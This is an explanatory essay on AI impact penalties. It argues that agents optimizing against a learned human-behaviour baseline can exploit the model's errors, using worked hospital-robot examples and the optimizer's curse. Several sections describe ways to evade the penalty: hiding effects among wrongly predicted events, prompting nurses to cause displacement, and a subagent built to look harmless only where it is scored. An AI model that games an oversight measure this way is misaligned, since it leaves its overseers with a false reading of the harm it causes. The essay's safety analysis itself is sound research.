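# How AI agents can exploit errors in learned human models used as impact baselines

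## Why would an impact penalty need a model of human behavior?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent changes the world from a baseline, the state or course of events against which they measure its impact. The idea comes from work on side effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers can usually specify a reward for the task, but listing everything the agent should leave alone is much harder, so they penalize change in general instead. When people share the agent's surroundings, they cause changes too, and separating the agent's impact from theirs requires predicting what they would have done without it. That prediction has to come from a human model, a learned predictor of what a person will do in a given situation. Such models contain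 errors, and an agent that optimizes hard enough may exploit them, making its measured impact smaller than its real impact. So far, this prediction about impact penalties rests on argument, and the measurements come from related settings.

A delivery robot carries medicines and specimens down a hospital corridor where nurses, porters and visitors are also moving things. By the end of a shift, a linen cart is blocking a doorway, two nurses have taken a longer route to the store room, and a patient has had her lunch late. Which of these changes did the robot cause? Field studies suggest that the answer varies with the ward. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) reviews work by Mutlu and Forlizzi, who found that one hospital unit welcomed a robot that another resented, depending on workload and how often the robot interrupted people. The review also describes a seven-month study on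 a nuclear medicine ward, where a delivery robot combined with a communication app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or on their stress, but making more walks was associated with feeling interrupted and stressed. Anyone who compared a busy week with the robot to a quiet week before it arrived could easily have blamed the robot for the effects of the workload.

### The penalty and its baseline

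Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals. With the baseline state shortened to b_t, it reads:

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

Here s_t is the state of the environment at time step t, and R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, such as one point per delivery. The baseline b_t is the state that some default or safe policy (a rule for choosing actions) would have produced by time t, starting from either the initial state s_0 or the previous state s_{t−1}. The function d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline state. The scale λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily impact counts against reward. If λ is too small, the penalty barely discourages side effects, and if it is too large, the agent won't do its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer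 who starts with a high λ and lowers it in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

Counting the objects that have moved would be a crude choice of d. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a subtler one:

d(s_t, b_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(reach(b_t; s) − reach(s_t; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and reach(x; s) is a number between 0 and 1 for how readily the agent can get from x to s. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one because it puts more states out of reach, whereas a measure based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline penalizes both equally.

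The result depends on b_t for any choice of d, so someone has to compute b_t. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) splits the problem into three parts: a default world to compare against, a measure of impact, and a model that predicts what an action will do.

Most of the debate over the default world concerns two baselines built on inaction. The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a problem with this baseline using a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the baseline soon contains a broken vase. After the agent rescues the vase and collects the reward, it is therefore penalized for the difference at every later step, until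 it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. The literature calls this behavior offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues tested eight versions of d in a small grid world, with 50 points for the rescue and episodes of 20 steps, and offsetting appeared under five of them.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its last one. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, another step of inaction leaves it off, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to undo it. All eight versions passed the vase test with this baseline. But if the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline and goes unpenalized. Adding rollouts, which are simulated continuations of events, from both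 the actual state and the baseline state fixes this. The agent is idle in both rollouts, and the vase breaks in the first but survives in the second, so the agent is penalized for the action that put it on the belt. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each action only once and doesn't penalize inaction.

### People in the baseline

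Suppose that d counts displaced objects and λ is 1, so the robot's penalty is 1 for each displaced object. Suppose also that the nurses on a ward will move six pieces of equipment in an hour if the robot does nothing. If the baseline assumes that nothing on the ward moves, the robot gets a penalty of 6 even when it has touched nothing. It can reduce the penalty to 2 by blocking the door of the equipment store so that the nurses can reach only two of the six pieces. Safety researchers call an agent clingy when it restricts other people's effects on the world as well as its own.

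Krakovna and colleagues produced this behavior, which they call interference, in a toy sushi restaurant. A belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who will eat it if it arrives. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the food. When the baseline was the starting state, agents under the relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. With either inaction baseline, they let the person eat, because the meal also happens in the baseline and so adds no penalty.

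Krakovna and colleagues achieved this with a perfect model of the environment, which they used to compute what would follow from inaction, and their diner followed a fixed rule. No such simulator exists for a real hospital ward. The meaning of "doing nothing" also becomes less clear when people are present. In an early proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) took it to mean that the agent was never deployed, while later work mostly means that the agent is present and takes a null action. The two are nearly equivalent when the agent is surrounded only by objects such as vases, but as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. On a ward, nurses have to steer beds around a motionless robot, and eventually one of them will report it as broken. The hospital might then buy a different robot, and the baseline would have to include that robot's actions.

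In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner set out a way to write people into the comparison explicitly. Call the human H, with policy π_H, and the machine M, with policy π_M. Let effects(π_H, π_M) be the set of all effects, immediate and long-term, that follow when each acts on its policy, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. If the machine makes a single choice, it should pay for

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, ∅)

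where the minus sign strikes out of the first set everything that also occurs in the second. The six pieces of equipment that the nurses would have moved anyway appear in both sets and drop out.

Repeated choices are harder because people respond to what the machine does, and the simple difference penalizes the machine for every response. Turner first tried to solve this by keeping the response the same in both runs. The human, H, behaves in each run as if it had watched the machine, M, carry out its plan, but in the second run M does nothing. This fails whenever M's action makes a new human action possible. Suppose M pushes a vase to the left and H decides to break it. In the second run, H makes the same motions with no vase in reach, so nothing breaks and M is penalized for H's decision.

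His final version therefore works turn by turn. At each turn, the agent simulates its plan up to and including that turn, followed by inaction, and compares this with a simulation that stops the plan one turn earlier. The agent is penalized for effects that occur only in the first simulation, provided they also occur at the same time step when the whole plan is carried out. An agent that knocks a vase off a table and catches it is therefore not penalized for breaking it, because the vase would break only if the agent stopped halfway. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan but does not depend on how many people are in the room.

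Turner saw a trade-off in how an impact penalty treats human decisions. If the penalty excludes their effects, an agent can avoid it by threatening or persuading people to do the damage. If the penalty includes all their effects, the agent has a reason to keep people from acting. He suspected that the trade-off was fundamental and hoped someone would show otherwise. Rollouts reduce the problem somewhat. Before the agent acts, the penalty for an action includes the human reactions that the rollout predicts, which favors actions that people will respond to with fewer changes. Afterwards, those reactions are part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them.

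All of this assumes, as Turner stated openly, that the agent can perfectly model other people and the consequences of its own actions. Without that assumption, π_H is an estimate, and part of it cannot be checked. Sensors can record what the nurses did after the robot entered the corridor, but not what they would have done at that moment had it stayed away. Lindner and colleagues, following Armstrong and Levinstein, suggest comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. They compare how likely a state is given the agent's actions with how likely it is given the baseline's, averaged over all outside disturbances. That seems a better fit for people, who rarely do exactly the same thing twice, but the agent still needs a model to estimate the probabilities. Prediction errors also affect the penalty differently under the two inaction baselines, since one needs a prediction that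 runs from the agent's first moment and the other starts afresh at every step.

### How researchers build human models

Roboticists have already built many human models, mostly to stand in for people while a robot trains. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from hand-written rules to models fitted to recordings. It also distinguishes open-loop models, which generate human actions without regard to the robot, from interactive ones, which react to it. This distinction matters a lot for an impact penalty. An open-loop model of a nurse predicts the same behavior whether or not the robot acts, so the penalty would count any effect the robot has through the nurse's behavior as zero.

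The simplest way to learn a model from recordings is behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to train the model to copy recorded human actions. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, did this for a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Their model takes a description of the kitchen as input and returns a probability for each of six possible actions. They had about 16 recorded games for each kitchen layout, each played by two humans. The models sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues had to add a rule that broke the deadlock with a random move.

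A model learned from human demonstrations has no data on situations the demonstrators never encountered. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the usual problem is that a small error by the copied policy, such as a misaligned grasp, leads to a state that nobody demonstrated, where the next error is more likely. A new kind of partner has a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues fitted their handover models to recordings of 13 pairs of people passing objects to one another, and those recordings don't show how a person takes an object from a machine. Replaying the recordings unchanged doesn't solve this. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that a replay assumes that the robot never leaves the recorded states and that the person's goals stay fixed, and both assumptions fail once the two adapt to each other. A hospital also can't assume that another hospital's data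 will apply to it. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) concludes that results from one deployment carry over only where the workflow and resources are comparable.

If the agent is a chatbot, the human behavior to predict is mostly text, and the model is usually a language model. It can be fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on things people have actually written. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI systems. They used only conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, so the data doesn't cover how people write to a newer assistant or to one that behaves oddly. To test for this limitation, they built a second simulator from later conversations with other assistants.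 Models can also be fine-tuned on data other than chat logs. Binz and colleagues trained their model Centaur on trial data from psychology experiments, according to *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026). That data contains plenty of evidence about choices in the laboratory but little about behavior in other settings, such as hospital corridors.

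The most common approach needs no new human data. The researcher tells a finished assistant model to play a person, sometimes adding an instruction such as to be impatient. The model draws on the text of its original training, as altered by the later training that made it an assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) argues that this later training causes the problem. A language model fresh from its first training imitates many different writers. Assistant training then pushes it toward one consistent voice, and it rarely produces the ambiguous, resistant or off-topic things that real people say. A short description does not bring them back, because a few traits fit a vast number of people. Suh and colleagues add that role-played users are so predictable that the next turn of the conversation is nearly fixed in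 advance for the assistant in training, whereas real users rephrase confusingly, skip steps and lose their temper. A model told to play a night nurse will produce an answer for any situation on the ward, including those for which it has no record of what any nurse did.

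## How could an agent make its impact look small by exploiting the human model?

An impact penalty depends on the difference between two courses of events, so errors in the human model matter only if they change that difference. Suppose, as before, that d counts displaced objects and λ is 1. Let N(a) be the number of objects out of place after an hour in which the robot carries out plan a, and N(∅) the number after an hour in which it does nothing. If the plan only adds to the disorder, the robot's true impact is N(a) − N(∅). The human model gives estimates of both numbers, with errors e(a) and e(∅), which are positive when the estimate is too high. So:

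measured impact = true impact + e(a) − e(∅)

If the model overestimates the number of objects the nurses move by 20 whatever the robot does, the errors cancel and the penalty is still right. But if the nurses normally move 60 objects an hour and the model overestimates this by a tenth only when the robot is idle, the measured impact is 6 units too low. Testing the model against recorded behavior might not reveal the problem, because a model that is off by a tenth looks accurate.

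Suppose the robot can choose between two plans. Under plan A, it makes all its deliveries in the ward's busiest hour, which earns a reward of 10 and leaves eight objects out of place that would otherwise have stayed put. Under plan B, it waits for a quieter hour and skips some deliveries, which earns 6 and displaces one object. The model correctly estimates plan B's impact as 1 but estimates plan A's as 2 instead of 8.

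| | Reward | True impact | True score | Measured impact | Score the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Plan B | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Plan B is better by 3 points, but the agent chooses plan A. An error of just over 3 points would have been enough to change its choice. This is model exploitation, which means scoring well by relying on a model's errors. It requires no intent, because the agent picks the plan with the higher score and may have no information about the error.

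A designer who suspected such an error might raise λ. In this example, plan B again scores higher than plan A once λ is above 4, but above 6 plan B's score is negative and the robot stays in its dock. If the estimated impact of plan A had been 0, no value of λ would help, because λ only multiplies the estimated impact.

### Three ways to hide six drip stands

Eight drip stands line the corridor, and under plan A the robot pushes all of them aside. The nurses would have left them alone. But the human model comes from a ward where nurses clear the corridor before the morning round, so it predicts that they would have moved six of the stands by the end of the hour. Those six are therefore out of place in the baseline too, and the robot is penalized only for the other two. In the formula, e(∅) is 6 and e(a) is 0.

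Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that any difference from the inaction baseline counts as the agent's doing. Any effect that also occurs in the baseline therefore does not count, even if the baseline is wrong.

Turner considered whether an agent could hide its effects among events that were going to happen anyway. His example was an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. To cause the same destruction without a penalty, the agent would have to cause it at the same time step, in the same way and to the same objects. An agent with a perfect model therefore has little room to do extra damage. With a learned model, the agent only has to match the *predicted* event, which might never have happened. A crude choice of d makes matching even easier. If the penalty compares the number of displaced objects counted by sensors with the number the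 model predicted, the robot could leave the drip stands alone and displace six wheelchairs instead.

The robot may also cause the nurses to displace stands. Suppose the robot pushes two stands aside and stops across the corridor, and the nurses then have to move the other six to get a bed past it. The rollout in which the robot acts should end with eight displaced stands, and the one in which it doesn't should end with none. An open-loop model ignores the robot, so the nurses leave the six stands where they are in both rollouts. The difference between the rollouts is then 2 instead of 8, because e(a) is −6 and e(∅) is 0. An interactive model can make the same mistake if its recordings contain too few blocked corridors to show how nurses respond to them. Someone inspecting the rollouts might not notice the error, since each shows a plausible hour on the ward.

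Finally, the model may predict a repair that never comes. The robot pushes all eight stands aside, and the model predicts that the nurses will soon put six of them back. The effect on the penalty depends on how it treats time. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two rollouts at every future step and give the step k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The weights add up to 1, so eight stands that stay out of place forever cost 8. If the model predicts that six of them will be back after five steps, and γ is 0.99, the penalty is

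2 + 6 · (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 2.3

Staff tidy up after one another, and a model learned from recordings of a ward without robots will reflect that. But those recordings can't show whether staff would also tidy up after a robot in the busiest hour of the day.

Predictions about repairs can also affect the distance measure d. Under relative reachability, how reachable a state is depends partly on the people around the agent. Krakovna and colleagues give a state N steps away a reachability of γ_r^N, where the discount factor γ_r is at most 1. Suppose the robot breaks an infusion pump that nobody will repair or replace. Every state with a working pump then drops to a reachability of 0. If the model wrongly predicts that a technician will replace the pump within ten steps, and γ_r is 0.99, those states keep a reachability of about 0.90. For a state that had a reachability of 1 before the accident, the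 measured loss is about 0.10 instead of 1. If γ_r is 1, delays don't matter and the measured loss is zero.

### What the choice of baseline changes

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the model makes a new prediction at every step, starting from a state that the agent's actions led to. The agent therefore influences which states the model predicts from when the penalty is calculated. For example, if a robot wedges open two fire doors and parks between them, its next penalty depends on what the model predicts in a situation that probably isn't in any recordings.

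Inaction rollouts don't require a full model of the environment, only predictions of what happens while the agent is idle. But many machines are rarely idle. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Even on an uneventful journey, its stepwise baseline therefore depends at every moment on how other drivers would react to a car whose driver has just let go of the wheel, and ordinary driving records contain few examples of that.

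Krakovna has used another driving example to criticize the stepwise baseline. A car is rewarded for reaching the end of a straight road, but a pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the way. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps going unless it brakes, so doing nothing means running the light and hitting the pedestrian. Rollouts from the moment of acceleration predict the collision, so the agent is penalized for accelerating, whether or not it brakes later. The collision is then the default and adds no further penalty, so even with a perfect model, the agent has no reason to stop. If the human model wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will jump clear, the penalty for accelerating disappears too. No later penalty replaces it, because an agent that does nothing matches its stepwise baseline by definition.

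The initial inaction baseline avoids this problem by comparing the car with one that never set off. It also starts from a fixed state, so the designers could compute the whole baseline before switching the agent on, and nothing the agent did afterwards would change the situations in which they needed predictions. But the agent can still match a wrong prediction. If the baseline wrongly predicts that nurses will have moved six drip stands by ten o'clock, the robot can move those six without penalty at any time after ten while the baseline still has them displaced.

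Long predictions are also less reliable. Suppose the robot makes a decision every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and at each step there is a 1 percent chance that the simulated ward permanently diverges from what the real ward would have done. A prediction one step ahead is right 99 percent of the time, but the chance that an hour-long prediction is still right at the end is 0.99³⁶⁰, or less than 3 percent. The stepwise baseline loses much of the advantage of short predictions when it adds the rollouts it needs to catch delayed effects. With the weights that Krakovna and colleagues use and a γ of 0.99, about half of the total weight would fall on steps after the simulation had gone wrong. Some of these errors would raise the penalty and others would lower it, but an agent that compares many plans will tend to pick those whose errors lower it.

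The exposure also depends on how much of the comparison comes from sensors. Suppose the hospital computes the penalty at the end of the hour by counting displaced objects and subtracting the number the model predicts for an hour with the robot idle. The count includes the effects of the nurses' reactions, whether or not the model predicted them, and any stands that nobody put back. With the initial baseline, counting corrects for reactions the model missed and repairs it wrongly predicted, up to the time of the count. It can't correct a wrong prediction of what the nurses would have done anyway, because the idle hour never took place. The hospital could switch the robot off on randomly chosen days and compare averages, which would soon show whether nurses clear the corridor in the mornings. It would learn much less about rare situations like the one with the fire doors.

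Counting helps less with the stepwise baseline. Suppose the nurses react one step after the robot blocks the corridor. The next comparison starts with the corridor already blocked, so a correct model includes their reaction in the new baseline and the robot isn't penalized for it. If the model fails to predict the reaction, the robot may be penalized, but for whatever it is doing at the time. Attributing the delayed effect to the action that caused it requires rollouts, which are simulated by definition.

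An agent that plans entirely in simulation chooses the plan with the best predicted score and gets no correction before it acts. A true count an hour later doesn't change what it has already done. An agent that learns by trial and error on a real ward could learn from the count, but the hospital would have to let it block the corridor a few times first.

### Would comparing probabilities help?

Much of what people do varies from day to day for reasons unrelated to the robot. Suppose a nurse takes the left corridor on half of her trips and the right corridor on the other half, whether or not a robot is on the ward. If the penalty compares one simulated trip with the robot to one without it, and each simulation picks a corridor independently, the two trips will differ half the time, and the robot will be penalized for a difference it didn't cause. Comparing probabilities solves this, since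 the chance that she goes left is one half in both cases.

Comparing probabilities also helps in environments that are very sensitive to small disturbances. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a state fundamentally different from the baseline. If the penalty weight λ is high, every action is penalized heavily and the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers λ until the agent can work, the penalty may be too small to prevent real side effects. Park (2023), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, explains that over long periods, a slight change anywhere in a chaotic system can lead to large changes anywhere else, yet events far apart in time become probabilistically independent. The flap of a butterfly's wings may determine whether a tornado occurs without making a tornado any more likely. According to *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, theories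 of causation differ widely on whether the flap causes the tornado. It seems better for an impact penalty not to count the tornado as an effect of the flap, and a penalty that compares probabilities doesn't count it.

Comparing probabilities does not correct for a model that is consistently wrong about people. If a drip stand has a 10 percent chance of being out of place after an hour in which the robot is idle, and a 90 percent chance after an hour in which it acts, the robot's effect is 0.8. But if the model puts the chance for the idle hour at 80 percent, the measured effect is only 0.1. Running the model more times would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

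The penalty can also fail when the agent has information that the penalty's model lacks. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, contrasted a butterfly that changes the weather a year later with someone who deliberately interferes with the climate so that a hurricane hits an important city. A good penalty would exclude the butterfly's effect and include the hurricane. But if its probabilities average over the weather details that the saboteur knows and uses, the penalty could be close to zero for both. Something similar could happen on a ward if the robot has learned that a certain nurse always moves the drip stands when it beeps twice, but the penalty is based on a model of the average nurse, who ignores the beeping. The robot can then get the corridor cleared with almost no penalty.

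One proposed answer to butterfly effects is to measure impact with a deliberately weak model of the world. People's models are weak in this way. Nobody can predict that taking a different route to work will eventually lead to the birth of one person instead of another, and nobody holds commuters responsible for it. But if the agent plans with a strong model while the penalty uses a weak one, the agent isn't penalized for any effect that only the strong model predicts. Weakening the agent's model as well would solve this problem, but Lindner and colleagues reject limits on an agent's ability to predict consequences, because it needs that ability to avoid side effects.

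Armstrong and Levinstein suggested a milder version, which is to describe the world in less detail. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop can use broad totals instead of modelling each customer. Hourly totals for a whole ward are probably easier to predict than the movements of individual nurses. But totals are also easier for an agent to match, as when the robot displaced wheelchairs instead of drip stands. Lindner and colleagues add that chaotic effects can also show up in the totals, and that an advanced agent may benefit from changing its own description of the world, in which case the designers would no longer control the level of detail.

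### Where the idea comes from

Turner's 2018 proposal assumed a perfect model, which he called omniscience. He noted that the proposal could assume a merely powerful model instead, but left that for later work, suggesting only that the machine might compare how likely a side effect was with and without its action. He also assumed that the machine could identify every relevant agent in its environment, and saw no way to avoid that assumption.

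In a comment on the post, Krakovna said she liked the turn-by-turn comparison and thought it could help prevent offsetting. But she saw a problem with delayed effects, including effects on people, because the penalty has to account for them in advance, based on a prediction, which she considered a lot to ask. Turner's proposal built on his earlier idea of a whitelist, a list of changes that an agent may make without a penalty. Krakovna wrote that since the proposal also wouldn't penalize butterfly effects that are hard to model, the agent would have an incentive to "channel its impact through butterfly effects" of changes on the list.

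Turner agreed that modeling such effects was a lot to ask, but said he had wanted to first look for a solution while ignoring practical limits and see where that led. He also explained that his simulations were meant to run indefinitely after each action, which would cover delayed effects, but only if the simulations were correct.

Krakovna's remark contains the main idea, which is that an agent penalized only for the effects its model predicts has a reason to prefer effects the model doesn't predict. She was writing about hard-to-model effects in general, though, not about a learned model of people. Her point seems to extend to an agent that benefits from errors in a learned prediction of what people would have done, but nobody seems to have developed this narrower version in detail. One reason may be that some of the people best placed to do so turned to other problems. Krakovna later wrote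 that she had moved on from impact measures and agreed that they were "not super useful for alignment", apart from clearing up confusion.

### Is this just an ordinary modeling error?

A skeptic could object that the problem isn't specific to models of people, because a faulty model of the conveyor belt in the vase example would cause it too. The model might wrongly predict that the belt would have carried the vase to its destruction anyway, miss that the agent's push starts the belt, or wrongly predict that the belt will bring the vase back. Each error lowers the measured impact in the same way as the corresponding error about nurses.

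The arithmetic in this objection is correct. The formula at the start of the section holds for errors about anything, and better models would help in every case, but the cases differ in how hard it is to improve the model.

Unlike a conveyor belt, which moves at the same speed whatever the agent's strategy is, people respond to what the agent does, and often to what they think it is doing. A nurse who has seen the robot stuck in a doorway three times may start moving equipment out of its way before it arrives. A model of her behavior that was accurate in the first week could be wrong by the fourth, even if the robot's software hasn't changed. When the robot changes its strategy, it also changes the behavior that the model has to predict, so data collected under the old strategy become less useful, while measurements of the belt's speed still hold.

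Data on new situations are also hard to collect. An engineer can run the belt a thousand times with the vase in different places, including places where it breaks, but a hospital can't block its corridors a thousand times to see what the nurses do, especially during an emergency. It has only recordings of normal work, perhaps with a different robot or none. The hospital can also ask its staff, and a nurse's opinion on whether she would have moved the drip stands is useful. But she is also predicting what she would have done in circumstances that didn't arise, and she may be wrong.

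Humans are not the only source of these problems. Guide dogs and other companies' robots also react to an agent, and the weather is hard to predict even though it doesn't react to anyone. But people both react to the agent and are hard to predict, and they are present almost everywhere a designer would want to limit an agent's impact.

### When the model is right

The manipulation that worried Turner works even if the agent's model of people is perfect, because it exploits the rule for assigning responsibility. If the penalty excludes the effects of human decisions, a robot whose goal is to clear the corridor could play an alarm until a nurse moves all eight drip stands. The robot predicts her reaction correctly, but it incurs no penalty because the result is attributed to her.

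To distinguish this from model exploitation, we can replace the human model with a perfect one and recompute the penalty. If the penalty now includes the hidden impact, the agent was benefiting from a model error. If it stays low, the penalty rule itself leaves the impact out. In the example of the robot that stopped across the corridor, a perfect model would predict that the nurses had to move six stands, and the rollouts would differ by eight instead of two. In the alarm example, the penalty would stay the same even with a better model.

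The other party doesn't have to be human. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent can build a second agent to act in its place and then do nothing for the rest of time. The first agent's behavior is then identical to inaction, so its penalty is zero no matter what the second agent does. Building the second agent could still incur a penalty. In the paper's examples, where every prediction is correct, the first agent avoids this by programming the second to behave harmlessly in exactly the circumstances used to calculate the penalty.

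The two problems may occur together. A robot could learn to sound its alarm because nurses respond to it, while the model predicts that they will ignore it. Correcting the model would reveal their response, but whether the robot was penalized for it would depend on the rule. In her comments on Turner's post, Krakovna suggested that the initial inaction baseline discourages manipulation better than the stepwise one because it keeps counting what people do in response to the agent. She thought the stepwise baseline was better at preventing offsetting, and wondered whether combining the two could avoid both problems. A combination would still need a prediction of what the nurses would have done if the alarm had never sounded.

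## Why does optimization find a human model's errors?

Any human model will be wrong about some of the things nurses do, so it may overestimate or underestimate a plan's impact. The robot picks the plan with the best predicted score, and a plan is more likely to score best if the model has underestimated its impact. The robot's penalties will therefore tend to be too low, even if the model overestimates impact as often as it underestimates it. If the robot picked its plans at random, those errors should average out over a year.

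### Picking the lowest prediction

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An analyst estimates the value of several options, and the decision-maker takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if the errors for each option average zero, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. If the options have equal true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

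An agent with an impact penalty looks for low numbers instead of high ones, but the effect is the same. Suppose the robot compares plans that all earn the same reward and all have a true impact of 5, and the model's prediction errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted impact averages about 3.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100, and 1.8 among 1,000. The plan the robot picks still has a true impact of 5. A machine can easily compare this many plans. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for self-driving cars that scores 135 candidate maneuvers in each of two rounds, ten times a second.

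The errors don't have to be normal or independent for the average to lean this way. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that carries over to impact. Write t for a plan's true impact and m for its measured impact. Let c be the plan the robot chooses, which has the lowest m, and let b be the plan with the lowest t. Then:

m(c) − t(c) ≤ m(c) − t(b) ≤ m(b) − t(b)

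The first step holds because b has the lowest true impact of any plan, and the second because c has the lowest measured impact. The model's errors do not affect which plan is b, so if the model is unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The error for the chosen plan therefore averages zero or less.

The effect is largest when all the plans have the same true impact, because then only the errors separate them. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. Spacing the values one standard deviation apart cut the shortfall from 0.85 to 0.54, and spacing them two standard deviations apart cut it to 0.21. These figures include the correction in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. They had first reported 0.22 for a spacing of one standard deviation because of a mistake in their simulation.

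Errors that all plans share don't favor any of them. If the errors for every pair of plans had a correlation of 0.75, the understatement in the ward example would be half as large. Plans share part of the error under the initial inaction baseline, because the predicted idle hour is the same for all of them. But a wrong prediction about six drip stands still helps only the plans that displace those six. Plans probably share less of the error under the stepwise baseline.

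When all the plans have the same true impact, the robot does no extra damage by choosing the one whose impact the model underestimates most. It does more damage when the model's predictions are less precise for the more harmful plans. Suppose there are 10 routine plans with a true impact of 3 and 100 unusual plans with a true impact of 5. The model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the routine plans and 1 for the unusual ones. On average, the lowest prediction is about 2.8 among the routine plans and about 2.5 among the unusual ones. The robot will pick an unusual plan about four times in five, even though the model's predictions are unbiased for every plan.

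This kind of arithmetic describes at least one real optimization process well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an answer. They used a large model as the true judge, trained much smaller models on its judgments, and then optimized answers against the small models. Their formula for how true quality changes with the amount of optimization fit the results closely, with an R² of 97 to 99 percent. They concluded that the process resembles choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons. Reward models predict ratings rather than actions, so this result supports the arithmetic but doesn't test it on a model of nurses.

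### Situations missing from the data

The assumption that a human model is unbiased is optimistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users, all built on language models, with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to adjust quietly instead of objecting. Such a simulated nurse might put the drip stands back without complaint, which would make the robot's impact look small. She might also comply too readily with the robot's prompts, which would make its impact look large. The robot would benefit from choosing plans that lead to the first error, where its impact looks too small.

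Developers normally test a model on held-out data, meaning recordings not used to train it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, use a simple example to show why a good result can mislead. In a version with numbers, a treatment's benefit rises in a straight line as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. The analyst has unlimited data, spread evenly over all doses, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line's typical (root-mean-square) error is about 6 percent of the maximum benefit, which looks excellent. But the line keeps rising, so an optimizer that relies on it picks a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 percent of the maximum and the real benefit is zero. The example has no random noise for the optimizer to select, but the model is wrong in one small region, and the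 optimizer picks a dose there. A second model fitted to fresh data would have the same fault and lead to the same dose.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to help them find work. They trained models on 33,000 invented refugees placed at random in 43 locations. In the simulation, the chance of a job depended on the person and on the place, but not on how well the two matched, so no reassignment could raise the overall employment rate. When they used a model to find the best assignment for 1,000 new refugees and then used the same model to evaluate it, the predicted gains reached around 60 percent, although the true gain was zero. Models retrained on resampled data often repeated much of the error.

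One unbiased way to check such an assignment is to look only at refugees whose recorded placement matches the proposed one and weight the results by how likely each placement was. With 43 locations, few placements matched, and the estimate was too noisy to be useful. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a moderate amount of data, enough to build a model that looks accurate but not enough to check the unusual decisions an optimizer tends to select. Most hospitals, with months of recordings of normal work, would probably be in that position.

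Training makes this worse because it keeps changing what the agent does. The situations the agent meets drift away from those in the data, which is called distribution shift. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on models of an agent's environment. They trained a model on data that one policy had collected, kept optimizing the policy without retraining the model, and tested the model on each new version of the policy. The model's error rose with the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the new policy and the one that had collected the data.

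Their theory also shows what a held-out test leaves out. Real performance is at least the predicted performance minus a correction, and most of that correction is proportional to

ε_m + 2ε_π

where ε_m is the model's error in situations that the old policy produced, and ε_π is how far the policy has moved since. A held-out test measures only ε_m. Even if that is zero, the guarantee weakens as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues considered this bound too pessimistic for practical use, which is why they measured the error directly.

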